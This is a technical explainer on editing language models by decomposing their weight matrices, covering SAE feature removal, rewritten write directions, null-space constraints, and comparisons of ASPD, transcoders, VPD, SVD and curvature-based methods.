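Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the SAE edit could be a strong competitor. They tested much larger models, Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, on ten languages, though not German or Italian. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average over the other nine, then removed the top two features for each language, one layer at a time. Cross-entropy rose far more in the chosen language than in the others. In some layers, removing both French features damaged the model's performance in French by more than the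 sum of their separate effects, as would happen if each feature partly compensated for the loss of the other.

They also ran into a version of the Italian problem. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features, which explains why removing the French features sometimes damaged Spanish. Their score makes this easy to miss because it can rank a shared feature above a purely French one. For example, a feature with an average activation of 10 in French and Spanish and 0 in the other eight languages scores 10 − 10/9 ≈ 8.9 for French, while a purely French feature with an average activation of 8 scores only 8.

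Deng and colleagues also answer the objection to constant steering by using a language feature to control when a steering vector acts. *Interpretable Fine Tuning Research Update* describes training scale factors on the SAE features themselves, which is a more direct counterpart to Bushnaq's method. Both approaches need the SAE to run alongside the model, whereas rescaling a subcomponent just produces a slightly different weight matrix.

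Other SAE results are mixed. *LangFIR* (2026) removed two features per language from Llama 3.1 8B and found negligible effects on other languages, but removing the English features barely affected English either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) suppressed language features in Llama 3.2 1B and tested the model on XWinograd, a multilingual test of identifying what a pronoun refers to. Suppressing the features in every layer seemed to hurt performance across languages, while suppressing them only in the middle layers had almost no effect. The features' effect on next-token prediction therefore did not reliably predict their effect on the task. The German experiment bases all its scores on cross-entropy, and a 67-million-parameter model is probably too weak for a test like XWinograd to add much.

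## Rewriting what a component writes

Deleting or rescaling a subcomponent can only remove, weaken, amplify or reverse something the model already does. To make the model respond in a new way, an editor can keep the read direction V and replace the write direction U with another vector, U′:

W′ = W + (U′ − U)Vᵀ

The subcomponent still responds to the same inputs as strongly as before, but it now adds something else to the matrix's output. The decomposition supplies V, but the editor has to find a U′ that produces the desired behaviour, either by constructing it from the model's unembedding matrix or by taking it from another subcomponent.

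### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

The 67-million-parameter model can continue emoticons such as ":)", ":-(" and "XD". Bushnaq and colleagues edited it to write "o" after the first character of every emoticon, which makes a surprised face. The edit has to use whatever in the model's activations distinguishes an emoticon's colon from other colons, because putting "o" after every colon would ruin times, lists and ratios.

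They found six subcomponents that respond to the first characters of emoticons but weakly or not at all to the same characters elsewhere. All six are in the MLP down-projection of layer 2, the third of the model's four layers (numbering starts at 0). The web version of the paper, published by Goodfire, lists the subcomponents' automatic labels.

| Subcomponent | Automatic label |
|---|---|
| 2.mlp.down:1672 | Predicts emoticon continuations after colon or equals |
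| 2.mlp.down:2359 | Punctuation marks starting an emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:2623 | Emoticon starter tokens predicting the rest of the emoticon |
| 2.mlp.down:3290 | Predicts emoticons and smiley faces |
| 2.mlp.down:3327 | Promotes emoticon completions after colons or semicolons |
| 2.mlp.down:3382 | Predicts emoticon continuations after colon, semicolon, or equals |

They edited 2.mlp.down:2359 and don't say why they preferred it. The other five components kept their original write directions, so they presumably still promote the usual endings, such as ")". The new write vector has to be long enough to outweigh their contributions.

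If u_o is the unembedding vector for "o", the edit replaces U with −αu_o/|u_o|, a vector of length α that points directly away from "o":

W′ = W − (U + αu_o/|u_o|)Vᵀ

The minus sign makes the edit promote "o" because V·x is negative on the tokens where this subcomponent matters. Suppose V·x is −2 at an emoticon's colon and α is 3. The edited subcomponent writes −2 times a vector that points 3 units away from "o", which adds 6 units towards "o" to the residual stream. The edit also removes the subcomponent's old contribution, −2U, so the total change is 2U plus the 6 units towards "o".

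The paper is inconsistent about whether the edit removes the old contribution. Its formula and main text replace U, but its captions describe keeping U and adding the "o" vector to it. The two versions differ most clearly when α is 0, where the formula deletes the subcomponent and the captions' version changes nothing. The difference matters less as α grows, because the new vector outweighs U.

Doubling α doesn't double the effect on the prediction, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before calculating the logits. Suppose the residual stream has length 8 and the edit adds 6 units in the "o" direction, at right angles to it. The new length is √(64 + 36) = 10, so after rescaling, the "o" component is 0.6 of the total length and the original content shrinks to 0.8 of its former size. If the edit adds 12 units instead, the "o" component rises only to 0.83, while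 the original content shrinks to 0.55. A very long write vector therefore works partly by shrinking everything else the model had computed at that token.

### How it compares with a LoRA

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRAs trained on the same down-projection matrix. Each training example was a token where the subcomponent is causally important, together with the 20 tokens on either side. The loss rewarded predicting "o" after the central token and penalised KL divergence from the original model on the other 40. Some LoRAs were trained on 10 of these examples and others on 947. The researchers weighed the average probability of "o" against damage near emoticons (surrounding KL) and across the whole dataset (global KL).

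The LoRAs trained on 10 examples did better than the manual edit on surrounding KL but not on global KL. The LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better on both. In its summary, Goodfire calls the manual edit's side effects "similarly low" to those of fine-tuning but acknowledges a remaining gap in performance.

The split result for the small LoRAs probably reflects their training text. Ten examples contain only about 400 tokens on which to penalise side effects, all close to emoticons, so training could easily miss damage to the model's predictions on legal documents or French. The manual edit's read direction came from a decomposition trained on billions of tokens of general text, which may be why that edit did less damage there. The small LoRAs' results suggest that limiting the penalty to text near emoticons matters, although a footnote in the paper describes the LoRA's training loss as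 equivalent to both KL measures.

The decomposition also helped the LoRAs, because it identified the emoticons in their training examples. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that component editing is promising where correctly labelled data is hard to obtain, or where people want an interpretable edit. Emoticons don't test the first advantage well, since a simple text search would find plenty of them in The Pile. A better test would use a distinction that is hard to search for, such as the one between "it" in "it is raining" and "it" in "it is on the table". Collecting 947 correctly labelled examples of that would take a lot of work, unless a subcomponent already made the distinction.

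The authors describe the experiment as very preliminary. They cherry-picked the task. They also used the first interpretable editing technique they tried, so the gap between the manual edit and the larger LoRAs could well narrow.

### Avoiding what the next layer reads

Some side effects probably arise because the changed residual stream passes through layer 3 before it reaches the unembedding, and layer 3 can respond to the added vector in ways the editor didn't intend. The change at an emoticon can affect predictions at later tokens only through layer 3's attention block.

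The model's tied embeddings may make this worse, because the model uses the same vector to predict a token and to represent that token in the input. Writing the "o" vector at a colon may therefore make layer 3 process the colon partly as if it were an "o". If one of that layer's attention subcomponents copies information about the previous token, it could pass this false signal on to the next position.

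Bushnaq and colleagues suggest looking for a write direction that disturbs layer 3 as little as possible while still pointing strongly towards "o" in the unembedding. The decomposition already contains much of the necessary information, since every subcomponent in layer 3 has a known read direction. Let û be the "o" vector scaled to length 1, and r the read direction of a layer 3 subcomponent, also scaled to length 1. Ignoring normalisation, that subcomponent will not respond to

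U′ = û − r(r·û)

For example, if û = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0), then U′ = (0, 0.8). The dot product of U′ with û is 0.64, compared with 1 for û itself, so the editor has to multiply U′ by about 1.56 to restore its direct effect on "o". The result, (0, 1.25), promotes "o" as much as û does and has no effect on the layer 3 subcomponent. But it is 25 per cent longer than û, so it may disturb other subcomponents more.

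To avoid several subcomponents at once, the editor subtracts the part of û that lies in the span of their read directions. Avoiding every subcomponent in layer 3 this way is probably impossible. The layer has 3,472 living subcomponents, and if at least 768 of them read the residual stream in linearly independent directions, those directions span the whole 768-dimensional space and the subtraction leaves nothing of û.

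Avoiding only the subcomponents used at a particular token is much more feasible. Layer 3 uses about 92 subcomponents per token on average, and some of these read other activations, such as the MLP's hidden neurons. Even if all 92 read the residual stream, at least 676 dimensions would remain, and a random vector would keep about 94 per cent of its length after the subtraction. But the "o" vector is not random and may overlap more with what layer 3 reads. The new write vector could also activate subcomponents that were previously unimportant at that token, so the editor would have to run the edited model and check which ones are active.

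If the main concern is protecting the text after the emoticon, the editor could concentrate on layer 3's key and value matrices. These determine whether later tokens attend to the emoticon and what they receive from it. The query matrix and the MLP affect the prediction at the emoticon itself, which is supposed to change. The query matrix and MLP would still matter on unrelated tokens where V·x isn't quite zero.

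Bushnaq and colleagues also propose combining subcomponents with LoRA training by restricting a LoRA's read or write directions to those of chosen subcomponents. For the emoticon edit, one could keep V fixed and train only the write vector, which has a fifth as many numbers as an unrestricted rank-one LoRA on the same matrix. V would still control where the edit acts, and gradient descent could find a write direction that works well after passing through layer 3, without the editor having to list what to avoid. In the German experiment, fixing a subcomponent's directions protected French and Spanish, which the training data had left unprotected. But that edit fixed both directions, so training the write vector might lose some of that protection.

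### Swapping "np" and "pd"

Vigouroux and Sharkey took the write directions for their edits from other subcomponents. In the 12-block model where they had erased the completions of "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they tried to swap the two completions, so that the model would write "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np".

The edit uses two pairs of subcomponents in block 9, each with one member specific to the numpy line and one specific to the pandas line. Subcomponents 35 and 52 belong to the attention value matrix and carry information from the second-to-last token, "numpy" or "pandas", to the last one, "as". Subcomponents 47 and 48 belong to the MLP down-projection. Methods such as ROME edit MLP matrices, on the assumption that facts are stored there, so they would not change the value pair.

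Within each pair, the edit keeps both read directions (V) and exchanges the write directions (U). Exchanging them without rescaling could make the effect too strong or too weak, because the decomposition doesn't fix the lengths of U and V separately. Doubling U and halving V leaves the subcomponent UVᵀ unchanged, but it would double the effect of giving that U to another subcomponent. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore rescaled the exchanged vectors by the ratio of the two subcomponents' inner activations (V·x).

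Call the numpy subcomponent's vectors Uₙ and Vₙ and its inner activation on the numpy line aₙ. Call the pandas subcomponent's vectors Uₚ and Vₚ and its inner activation on the pandas line aₚ. The new write directions are

Uₙ′ = (aₚ/aₙ)Uₚ and Uₚ′ = (aₙ/aₚ)Uₙ

If aₙ is 4 and aₚ is −2, the numpy subcomponent's new write direction is −0.5Uₚ. On the numpy line it contributes 4 × −0.5Uₚ = −2Uₚ, which is what the pandas subcomponent contributed on the pandas line before the edit. The ratio also gives the correct sign, which the editor had to work out separately for the emoticon edit.

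This calculation assumes that each subcomponent has an inner activation near zero on the other's line. In the example above, if the pandas subcomponent also had an inner activation of 1 on the numpy line, it would now add −2Uₙ there, along with the intended −2Uₚ. The pairs therefore had to be highly specific to their prompts.

The edits worked on both import lines, including where the lines appeared in natural code. On most tokens from The Pile, the KL divergence from the original model was below 0.1, including where the original model predicts "np" or "pd" in unrelated contexts. Those contexts are the best test of specificity, because an edit that swapped the two abbreviations everywhere would fail there. The edited subcomponents therefore seem to be tied to the import lines and not to the abbreviations in general.

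A KL divergence of 0.1 is a looser standard than the 0.01 that Vigouroux and Sharkey reported for the erasures. It allows a token's probability to change by as much as 0.22, compared with about 0.07. "Most tokens" is also a weak guarantee, because the edit's side effects might be concentrated in a small amount of Python code. They tried only these two pairs, which gives little idea of how often such a swap would succeed, and they did not compare the swap with a LoRA trained to exchange the same completions.

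Vigouroux and Sharkey appear to have made a separate edited model for each pair. This may have been necessary, because two edits that work separately could cancel when combined. Suppose the value swap makes the activations at "as" on the numpy line resemble those on the pandas line. The MLP in the same block comes after the attention, so its pandas subcomponent would then respond. If the editor had also swapped the MLP pair, that subcomponent would write the direction for "np", and the second swap would partly undo the first. An editor who wants to rewrite several parts of one pathway should therefore test the edits together.

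Borrowing a write direction has some advantages over constructing one. The later blocks already turn the borrowed vector into the desired completion on a very similar prompt, so it is less likely to have strange effects there. This may explain why the swap worked even though the edit was further from the output than in the emoticon experiment. Borrowing also works in a value matrix, whose output is not yet in the residual stream. An editor can't simply write an unembedding vector there, because the attention output matrix would transform it before it reached the residual stream.

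The main drawback is that another subcomponent must already do what the editor wants. For example, no obvious donor exists for making the model write "import numpy as nu". The donor's write direction also has to be accurate. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated a decomposition of the 4-block model with a different random seed, the write directions in the query and key matrices matched less well between the two runs than the other vectors did. They suspect that a decomposition can shift the directions used by both matrices together without changing the attention pattern. Swaps in those two matrices may therefore be less reliable than swaps in a value or down-projection matrix.

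### Constraining what an edit reads

An editor can also reduce side effects by adjusting the read direction of the change, which determines where the edit acts. Researchers who edit facts have developed null-space methods for this. ROME, in the simplified form given by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, adds this matrix to an MLP down-projection:

(v − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

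Here k is the activation that represents the subject of the fact, and v is the output that would make the model give the new answer. The read direction is k, so the edit also affects any other activation that overlaps with k.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced a way to remove this overlap. It collects activations from knowledge that should stay the same and places them in the columns of a matrix K₀. It then finds the directions at right angles to all of them, which form the null space, and builds a matrix P that projects onto those directions. If the original update is D, the constrained update is DP, and

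DPK₀ = 0

The edit therefore leaves the matrix's output unchanged on every activation in K₀, whatever it writes and however strong it is. The same projection would work for a component edit. In place of dVᵀ, where d is the change in the write direction, the editor would add

d(PV)ᵀ

For example, the earlier illustration of side effects used V = (0.6, 0.8), a target activation of (3, 4) and an unrelated activation of (4, −2.5). The original V gives 5 on the target and 0.4 on the unrelated activation. Removing the part of V that lies along the unrelated activation leaves about (0.528, 0.845), which gives about 4.96 on the target and 0 on the unrelated activation. This removes the side effect and reduces the intended effect by less than 1 per cent.

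In real models, activations from a broad sample of text may vary at least slightly in every direction, leaving no exact null space. *AlphaEdit* therefore keeps the directions in which the preserved activations barely vary. Preserving a wider range of text leaves fewer of these directions, and PV may become too weak to produce the intended change.

The guarantee also covers only the activations in K₀. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the method's main editing scores on the three models from the original paper. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99 per cent of the edited facts. But the specificity score on CounterFact, which tests facts about similar subjects, fell from 89.5 to 69.0 per cent. For the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it fell from 83.4 to 75.7 per cent. Edited facts and facts about similar subjects may have overlapping activations,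 and preserving the activations in K₀ evidently didn't protect all the facts about similar subjects.

They also found that the method's advantage was uneven across newer models, which they attribute to differences in architecture. Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. That decline matters less for parameter components, since nobody has made more than a few such edits to one model. The loss of specificity is more relevant because it shows that a method can have an exact mathematical guarantee for one set of activations and still do a lot of damage outside that set.

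The projection would probably be more useful for rewriting parameter components than for deleting them. The decomposition's training already limits how much deleting a subcomponent harms unrelated tokens, but it doesn't limit the harm from rewriting one. Projecting V during a deletion would also leave part of the subcomponent in place.

An editor could also combine the two constraints, using P to limit where the edit acts and choosing a write direction that has little effect on the next layer. For the emoticon edit, K₀ would contain activations from colons in times, ratios and lists, and the write vector would be chosen to have little effect on the key and value subcomponents in layer 3. Neither Bushnaq and colleagues nor Vigouroux and Sharkey report trying either constraint on a component edit.

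## Comparing decompositions by how well their edits stay local

Each component edit described so far changes a behaviour that a researcher picked by hand in a small model. These edits show that some components make good targets, but not which kind of decomposition is best for editing. In September 2026, Cao and colleagues compared several kinds by deleting components for hundreds of automatically chosen targets and measuring how much of the resulting change fell on the target. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP up-projection in GPT-2 small, an MLP down-projection in Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion).

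### How ASPD ties weights to features

Ideally, each component would affect only a few of the features that describe the model's activations. Training for this directly would mean switching off each component and checking every feature at each training step. The Gemma and Qwen runs have 36,864 components and as many features, which makes about 1.4 billion pairs to check. ASPD avoids this by pairing each component with one feature from the start.

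At each token, an encoder reads the residual stream r and gives every feature a score, keeping about 32 scores above zero on average. A decoder rebuilds r from these scores, as in an SAE. The same scores also act as switches for the weight components. If a feature's score is above zero, its component is fully on, and otherwise it is off. The components that are on have to reproduce the matrix's output:

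ŷ = Σ U_c(V_c·x), summed over the components c whose features are active

Training reduces two errors together: the gap between r and its reconstruction, and the gap between Wx and ŷ. VPD instead compares the whole model's final predictions with and without ablations. Cao and colleagues argue that an error measured at the matrix is easier to learn from in a deep model, because the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

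The encoder reads the residual stream because, when it read activations inside a block, most components became nearly dead, active on only a few unrelated tokens. For an attention output matrix, it reads the stream just after the attention block, because attention has by then brought in information from other tokens. In Qwen, the switches therefore depend partly on the output the components are supposed to reproduce.

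### Reading a transcoder as a decomposition

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate part of a model, usually a whole MLP block. It has a large hidden layer in which few units are active at once, and each unit has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. Ignoring constant offsets, an active unit adds d(e·x) to the output, just as a subcomponent with V = e and U = d does. Cao and colleagues therefore trained transcoders on single matrices and treated each unit as a weight component.

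In a transcoder, e both reads the input and determines whether the unit is on, so an active unit always has a positive V·x. ASPD determines whether a component is on separately, from the residual stream, so V·x can have either sign while the component is on.

Neither kind of switch applies once the weights are edited. If V·x is −3 at some token, the transcoder's unit is off, but subtracting UVᵀ from the model's actual weight matrix still adds 3U to the output at that token.

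### The editing test

To choose targets without favouring ASPD's own features, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the output of each matrix. They drew targets from features active on at least 100 of a million tokens but on fewer than 20 per cent of them. Each edit targeted between one and 50 features.

They ranked the components for each target feature j by an estimated effect:

effect = (E_j·U_c) × the average of g_c(V_c·x) over the tokens where feature j is active

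E_j is the SAE's encoder vector for the feature, so E_j·U_c measures how directly the component writes to the feature. The factor g_c is the component's switch, or its causal importance in VPD. For each target feature, they subtracted the 1 to 50 highest-ranked components from W, then ran the million tokens through the edited model.

The main text describes the score as the change in the target features divided by the change in the others, but the formula in the appendix divides by the total:

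localization = T / (T + N)

T is the sum of the average absolute changes in the target features, and N is the same sum for all the other features. A score of 1 means only the targets changed. The two definitions give nearly the same value when scores are low. For example, a localization of 0.053 corresponds to a T/N of 0.056.

Finally, they divided each score by the score for deleting the same number of randomly chosen components from the same decomposition. The table shows this ratio first, followed by the localization score in brackets.

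| Targets | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | ASPD | 3.1 (0.040) | 2.7 (0.013) | 6.7 (0.053) |
| One | Transcoder | 3.0 (0.049) | 4.3 (0.012) | 2.5 (0.050) |
| One | VPD | 0.9 (0.017) | 0.5 (0.004) | 0.9 (0.020) |
| Several | ASPD | 2.8 (0.022) | 1.8 (0.008) | 11.1 (0.044) |
| Several | Transcoder | 2.4 (0.027) | 4.0 (0.008) | 2.0 (0.039) |
| Several | VPD | 0.9 (0.015) | 0.4 (0.004) | 0.8 (0.017) |

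ASPD has by far the best ratio on Qwen. The transcoder has the best ratio on Gemma, although its margin of error overlaps with ASPD's for single targets. VPD's chosen components do no better than random ones on any model, and do clearly worse on Gemma.

The scores in brackets are low for every method. Even the best, 0.053, means that for each unit of change in the target feature, the other features changed by about 18 units in total. For comparison, the SAE uses about 32 features per token, so an edit that changed all of those equally and no others would score about 0.03 for a single target. The edits may be somewhat more local than these scores suggest, because some of the other features probably mean nearly the same as the target and should change with it. The scores also average over deletions of up to 50 components, and deleting just one may do less damage.

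ASPD and the transcoder are close on all three models, and the scores in brackets also change how they compare. On Qwen, dividing each single-target score by its ratio gives a random score of about 0.008 for ASPD and 0.020 for the transcoder. ASPD's higher ratio therefore comes almost entirely from its random components scoring worse, rather than its chosen components scoring better. On Gemma, the same effect works in reverse and puts the transcoder ahead. Both methods' plain scores are still roughly 1.5 to 3 times VPD's.

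The random deletions match the chosen ones only in number. The chosen components may well be larger or active more often, which could explain part of any difference between the two.

### What the score leaves out

The averages in T and N cover only the tokens where at least one target feature was active. If a single target feature is active on 100 of the million tokens, the score leaves out the other 999,900. An edit could therefore score well and still ruin the model's predictions on unrelated text.

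This matters most for ASPD and the transcoder. When a component's switch is off for a token, V·x has no effect on the reconstruction of the matrix's output, so that part of the training doesn't discourage V from responding strongly to the token. Target-only decompositions have a similar weakness. VPD does discourage such responses, because its masks often leave unneeded subcomponents partly on. The score therefore leaves out the text on which VPD's extra training should help most.

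The missing switch also affects the ranking. Suppose an ASPD component is on at 10 per cent of a feature's tokens, with V·x = 10, and off at the rest, with V·x = −2. The ranking uses an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1. But the deletion acts at all of the feature's tokens, where V·x averages 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it pushes the feature in the opposite direction from what the ranking predicts. The score doesn't show this because it uses absolute changes, which count strengthening a feature the same as weakening it.

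The score also doesn't measure how strong an edit is. Halving a target feature and reducing it by 1 per cent can give the same score if the other features change in proportion. Cao and colleagues don't report KL divergence or cross-entropy for these edits either, so we can't tell whether the model's predictions changed at all. A large change in an SAE feature might have little effect on later layers, or a small change might have a large one.

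The SAE may also slightly favour ASPD and the transcoder. It was trained separately, but it selects its active features the same way they do, has as many features as they have components, and uses the same target of 32 active features per token. Its features are therefore likely to resemble theirs more than VPD's.

### Whether VPD had a fair trial

Cao and colleagues trained the VPD decompositions themselves, and on the two larger models the training seems to have failed. They had another language model pick the odd one out from five passages, four where a component was active and one from a different component. Guessing scores 0.2. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small but only 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, while ASPD scored between 0.57 and 0.68. On Gemma, two VPD components shared on average 44 per cent of the distinct tokens that activated either of them, compared with 3 per cent for ASPD.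 Components that overlap this much are unlikely to allow targeted edits.

The failure could come from poor settings. The VPD runs used the same loss weights on all three models, even though the importance penalty is one of the settings that VPD's developers found most sensitive. Cao and colleagues found that this penalty was often too weak or too strong. They tried adjusting it automatically to target 32 active components, but the editing results on the larger models didn't improve, and on GPT-2 small the single-target ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.2. They also tried ignoring causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. This raised VPD's odd-one-out score on GPT-2 small to 0.53, about level with the transcoder, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. These checks make it less likely that a badly set importance penalty caused the failure, but they didn't test the other settings.

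Decomposing one matrix at a time may also put VPD at a disadvantage. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of a four-layer model together. In a much deeper model, changing a single matrix may alter the final predictions too little to guide training. If so, adding ASPD's local reconstruction error to VPD should help. Adding it raised the single-target ratio only from 0.5 to 0.7 on Gemma and from 0.9 to 1.1 on Qwen, and both increases are within the margin of error.

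VPD did better in its developers' own comparison with transcoders. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their 67-million-parameter model with sparse reconstructions, VPD raised cross-entropy less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives. They didn't compare edits, so their result doesn't contradict the low editing scores, but it suggests that VPD can work well when its developers tune it.

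VPD's developers don't appear to have replied to the ASPD study, and a copy of their paper from October 2026 doesn't discuss it. In a May post read out on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Their paper is more cautious, listing the model's small size as a limitation and suggesting that larger models may need better adversaries and causal importance networks. The new results show that VPD is hard to apply to larger models, but they can't show that its components are inherently bad for editing until someone who knows the method well has tuned it on a model like Gemma or Qwen.

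### Subtracting parts that don't add up to the matrix

VPD's subcomponents and Delta component sum to W, so deleting a subcomponent removes one of the terms that make up the matrix. ASPD and the transcoder don't require their components to sum to W. An editor can still subtract UVᵀ from W, but W may not contain UVᵀ in any useful sense.

Suppose W is the two-dimensional identity matrix, and every input is a unit vector at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees. A decomposition with switches could use four components, one per direction, each with U and V both equal to the unit vector in that direction. With only the matching component on, it reproduces every output exactly. But the four components add up to 2W. Subtracting the first from W removes the output for inputs at 0 degrees. It also removes 0.71 units along the 0-degree direction from the output for inputs at 45 degrees, where that component's switch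 was off. Subtracting all four leaves −W, which outputs the reverse of every input instead of zero.

VPD would reject these components because leaving the unneeded ones on doubles the output. The requirement that the components add up to W also helps to rule them out. A commenter on the post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, which is about VPD's predecessor, argues that a method can't split a matrix that performs a single linear transformation into more, sparser pieces, because they would no longer add up to the original weights.

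Cao and colleagues tested the effect of the requirement by penalising the transcoder when its components didn't add up to W. The single-target localization scores hardly changed, going from 0.049 to 0.046 on GPT-2 small, from 0.012 to 0.013 on Gemma and from 0.050 to 0.047 on Qwen. The ratio to random roughly halved on GPT-2 small and Gemma, again mainly because the random baseline changed. The components became harder to interpret, with the odd-one-out score on Qwen dropping from 0.60 to 0.36.

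Adding random ablations to the transcoder's training did more harm, lowering the localization score to 0.016 on GPT-2 small and 0.018 on Qwen. But in the version of VPD with the local error, removing the ablation losses made edits much less local on all three models. Because of these mixed results, Cao and colleagues left both requirements out of ASPD without testing them on ASPD itself. They still think training with ablations could make components easier to edit independently.

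Someone editing a model with ASPD could at least use Christensen and Riggs Smith's suppression formula to remove only as much of a component as W contains, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Deleting a query and a key component

ASPD has also produced an edit with a more recognisable target. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together, with 6,144 components per matrix, and looked for the components involved in the "Mary" circuit, using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In layer 8, one attention head attends from the final "to" back to the second "John", and its output makes later heads less likely to select that name.

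Attention depends on how well a query matches a key. A query component and a key component together add this amount to the head's attention score, before the softmax:

(V_q·x)(V_k·x′)(U_q·U_k)/√d

Here x comes from the token that is attending, x′ from the token it might attend to, and d is the head size. The dot product U_q·U_k uses only the parts of the two write directions that belong to that head. In the layer 8 head, a query component for prepositions and a key component for names and pronouns contributed strongly to the attention from "to" to "John". The key component responds more strongly when the name has appeared before. Subtracting both components from their matrices substantially reduced that attention.

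A similar edit in layer 4 shows why it helps to choose rarely active components. One head there attends to the previous token. Deleting components active on 8.5 and 23.2 per cent of tokens weakened this attention at many positions in the prompt. Deleting components that respond to names and to the tokens after them had its largest effect on the attention from "went" to the first "John".

These edits are more direct evidence that ASPD can find parts the model uses than the localization scores are, but Cao and colleagues show them on only one prompt. They report how the attention pattern changed in the edited head, but not in the layer's other heads, which share the same query and key matrices. Deleting a general component for prepositions could easily affect those heads. Cao and colleagues also don't report whether the layer 8 edit made the model less likely to answer "Mary", and it may not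 have, since other heads in this circuit can compensate for missing ones.

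## Editing with other ways of splitting the weights

VPD, tPD and ASPD all get their components through training. Other methods get parts with less compute, by factorising a matrix, measuring how the loss responds to changes in the matrix, reusing an existing SAE, or taking the attention heads and neurons already in the architecture. Researchers have used most of these methods to change recognisable behaviours in models with billions of parameters, whereas most edits to VPD and tPD components were in models with fewer than 100 million.

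### Singular directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix of rank r as

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_r u_r v_rᵀ

The read directions v are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions u. The singular values s give the strength of each piece, ordered from largest to smallest. Computing the directions and singular values requires no training or text.

In 2022, researchers found that these directions were often interpretable in GPT-2 models. They multiplied each direction by the unembedding matrix and looked at the tokens with the highest scores. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 medium (about 350 million parameters) had separate directions for cold, rain and dogs. When the researchers used GPT-3 to label the leading directions in the MLP matrices, it gave a common theme for about 70 to 80 per cent of them, although it also tended to give themes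 that weren't there.

They then edited the head by subtracting one piece, s·uvᵀ, from its combined value and output matrix. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", removing the "fire" direction lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions from the same head. Comparing against other directions is a sensible control, but they didn't report side effects on ordinary text. Removing a direction from a single head or MLP rarely changed what the model did, apparently because many layers do similar work.

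The larger problem is that the SVD's directions must be at right angles, while nothing in training forces a model's mechanisms to be. Suppose a matrix does two jobs, writing (1, 0) in response to V₁ = (1, 0) and (0, 1) in response to V₂ = (0.28, 0.96). Subtracting the piece for the first job removes 1 unit of output on an input along V₁ and 0.28 units on an input along V₂. The SVD of the same matrix has write directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), each of which mixes the two jobs equally. Subtracting the larger SVD piece removes (0.64, 0.64) from the output on either input, so it damages both jobs by the same amount.

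This happens even though the matrix has only as many jobs as dimensions, and superposition makes the mixing worse.

Singular directions can also be unstable. If two singular values are equal, rotating their two pairs of directions together leaves the matrix unchanged. If the values are only close, a tiny change in the weights can rotate the directions a lot, so deleting the tenth direction might have quite different effects before and after a little fine-tuning.

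The idea is still in use. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes reading the singular directions of MLP matrices as a less compute-intensive alternative to training SAEs. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained transformers with those expected from random matrices and found signs of learning among the smallest as well as the largest, so an editor can't assume that the pieces with small singular values are noise.

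### How sharply the loss responds

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, including Bushnaq, split weight matrices by how much the model's loss depends on each part. They wanted to stop a model from reciting its training data word for word.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. If the model starts at a minimum, moving a small distance ε in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cε². A memorised passage tends to have high curvature, because a small change to the weights it depends on ruins the recitation. Its curvature can still be low when averaged over many texts. Suppose a shared mechanism has a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 texts, while one memorised text has a curvature of 50 in a direction that none of the others use. The averages are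 1 for the shared mechanism and 0.05 for the memorised text. Low average curvature may therefore point to memorisation.

An approximation called K-FAC makes the average affordable. For each matrix, Merullo and colleagues collected two tables of statistics from about 20 million tokens. One describes which directions vary most in the incoming activations, and the other does the same for the gradients at the matrix's output. The eigenvectors of the first table are read directions v_j, with eigenvalues μ_j. The eigenvectors of the second are write directions u_i, with eigenvalues λ_i. Each pair gives one rank-one part of the matrix:

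C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j

The estimated curvature of that part is λ_iμ_j. The parts sum exactly to W, and there are as many of them as W has entries, far more than its rank. But they share a small set of mutually orthogonal read directions, so the SVD's main constraint still applies.

The edit ranks the parts by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and drops the rest. Suppose λ is 8 or 2 and μ is 5 or 1. The four parts then have curvatures of 40, 10, 8 and 2, totalling 60. The part with curvature 40 is enough to account for 60 per cent of the total, so this moderate-sounding setting drops three of the four parts.

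The main experiment kept 60 per cent of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. The on-target test used held-out passages from the training data that the model could recite, and a separate set of famous historical quotes. One baseline was BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to train an on/off mask over individual MLP weights. The other baseline dropped the smallest singular directions.

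| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited exactly | Quotes recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Drop low-curvature parts | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Drop small singular directions | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

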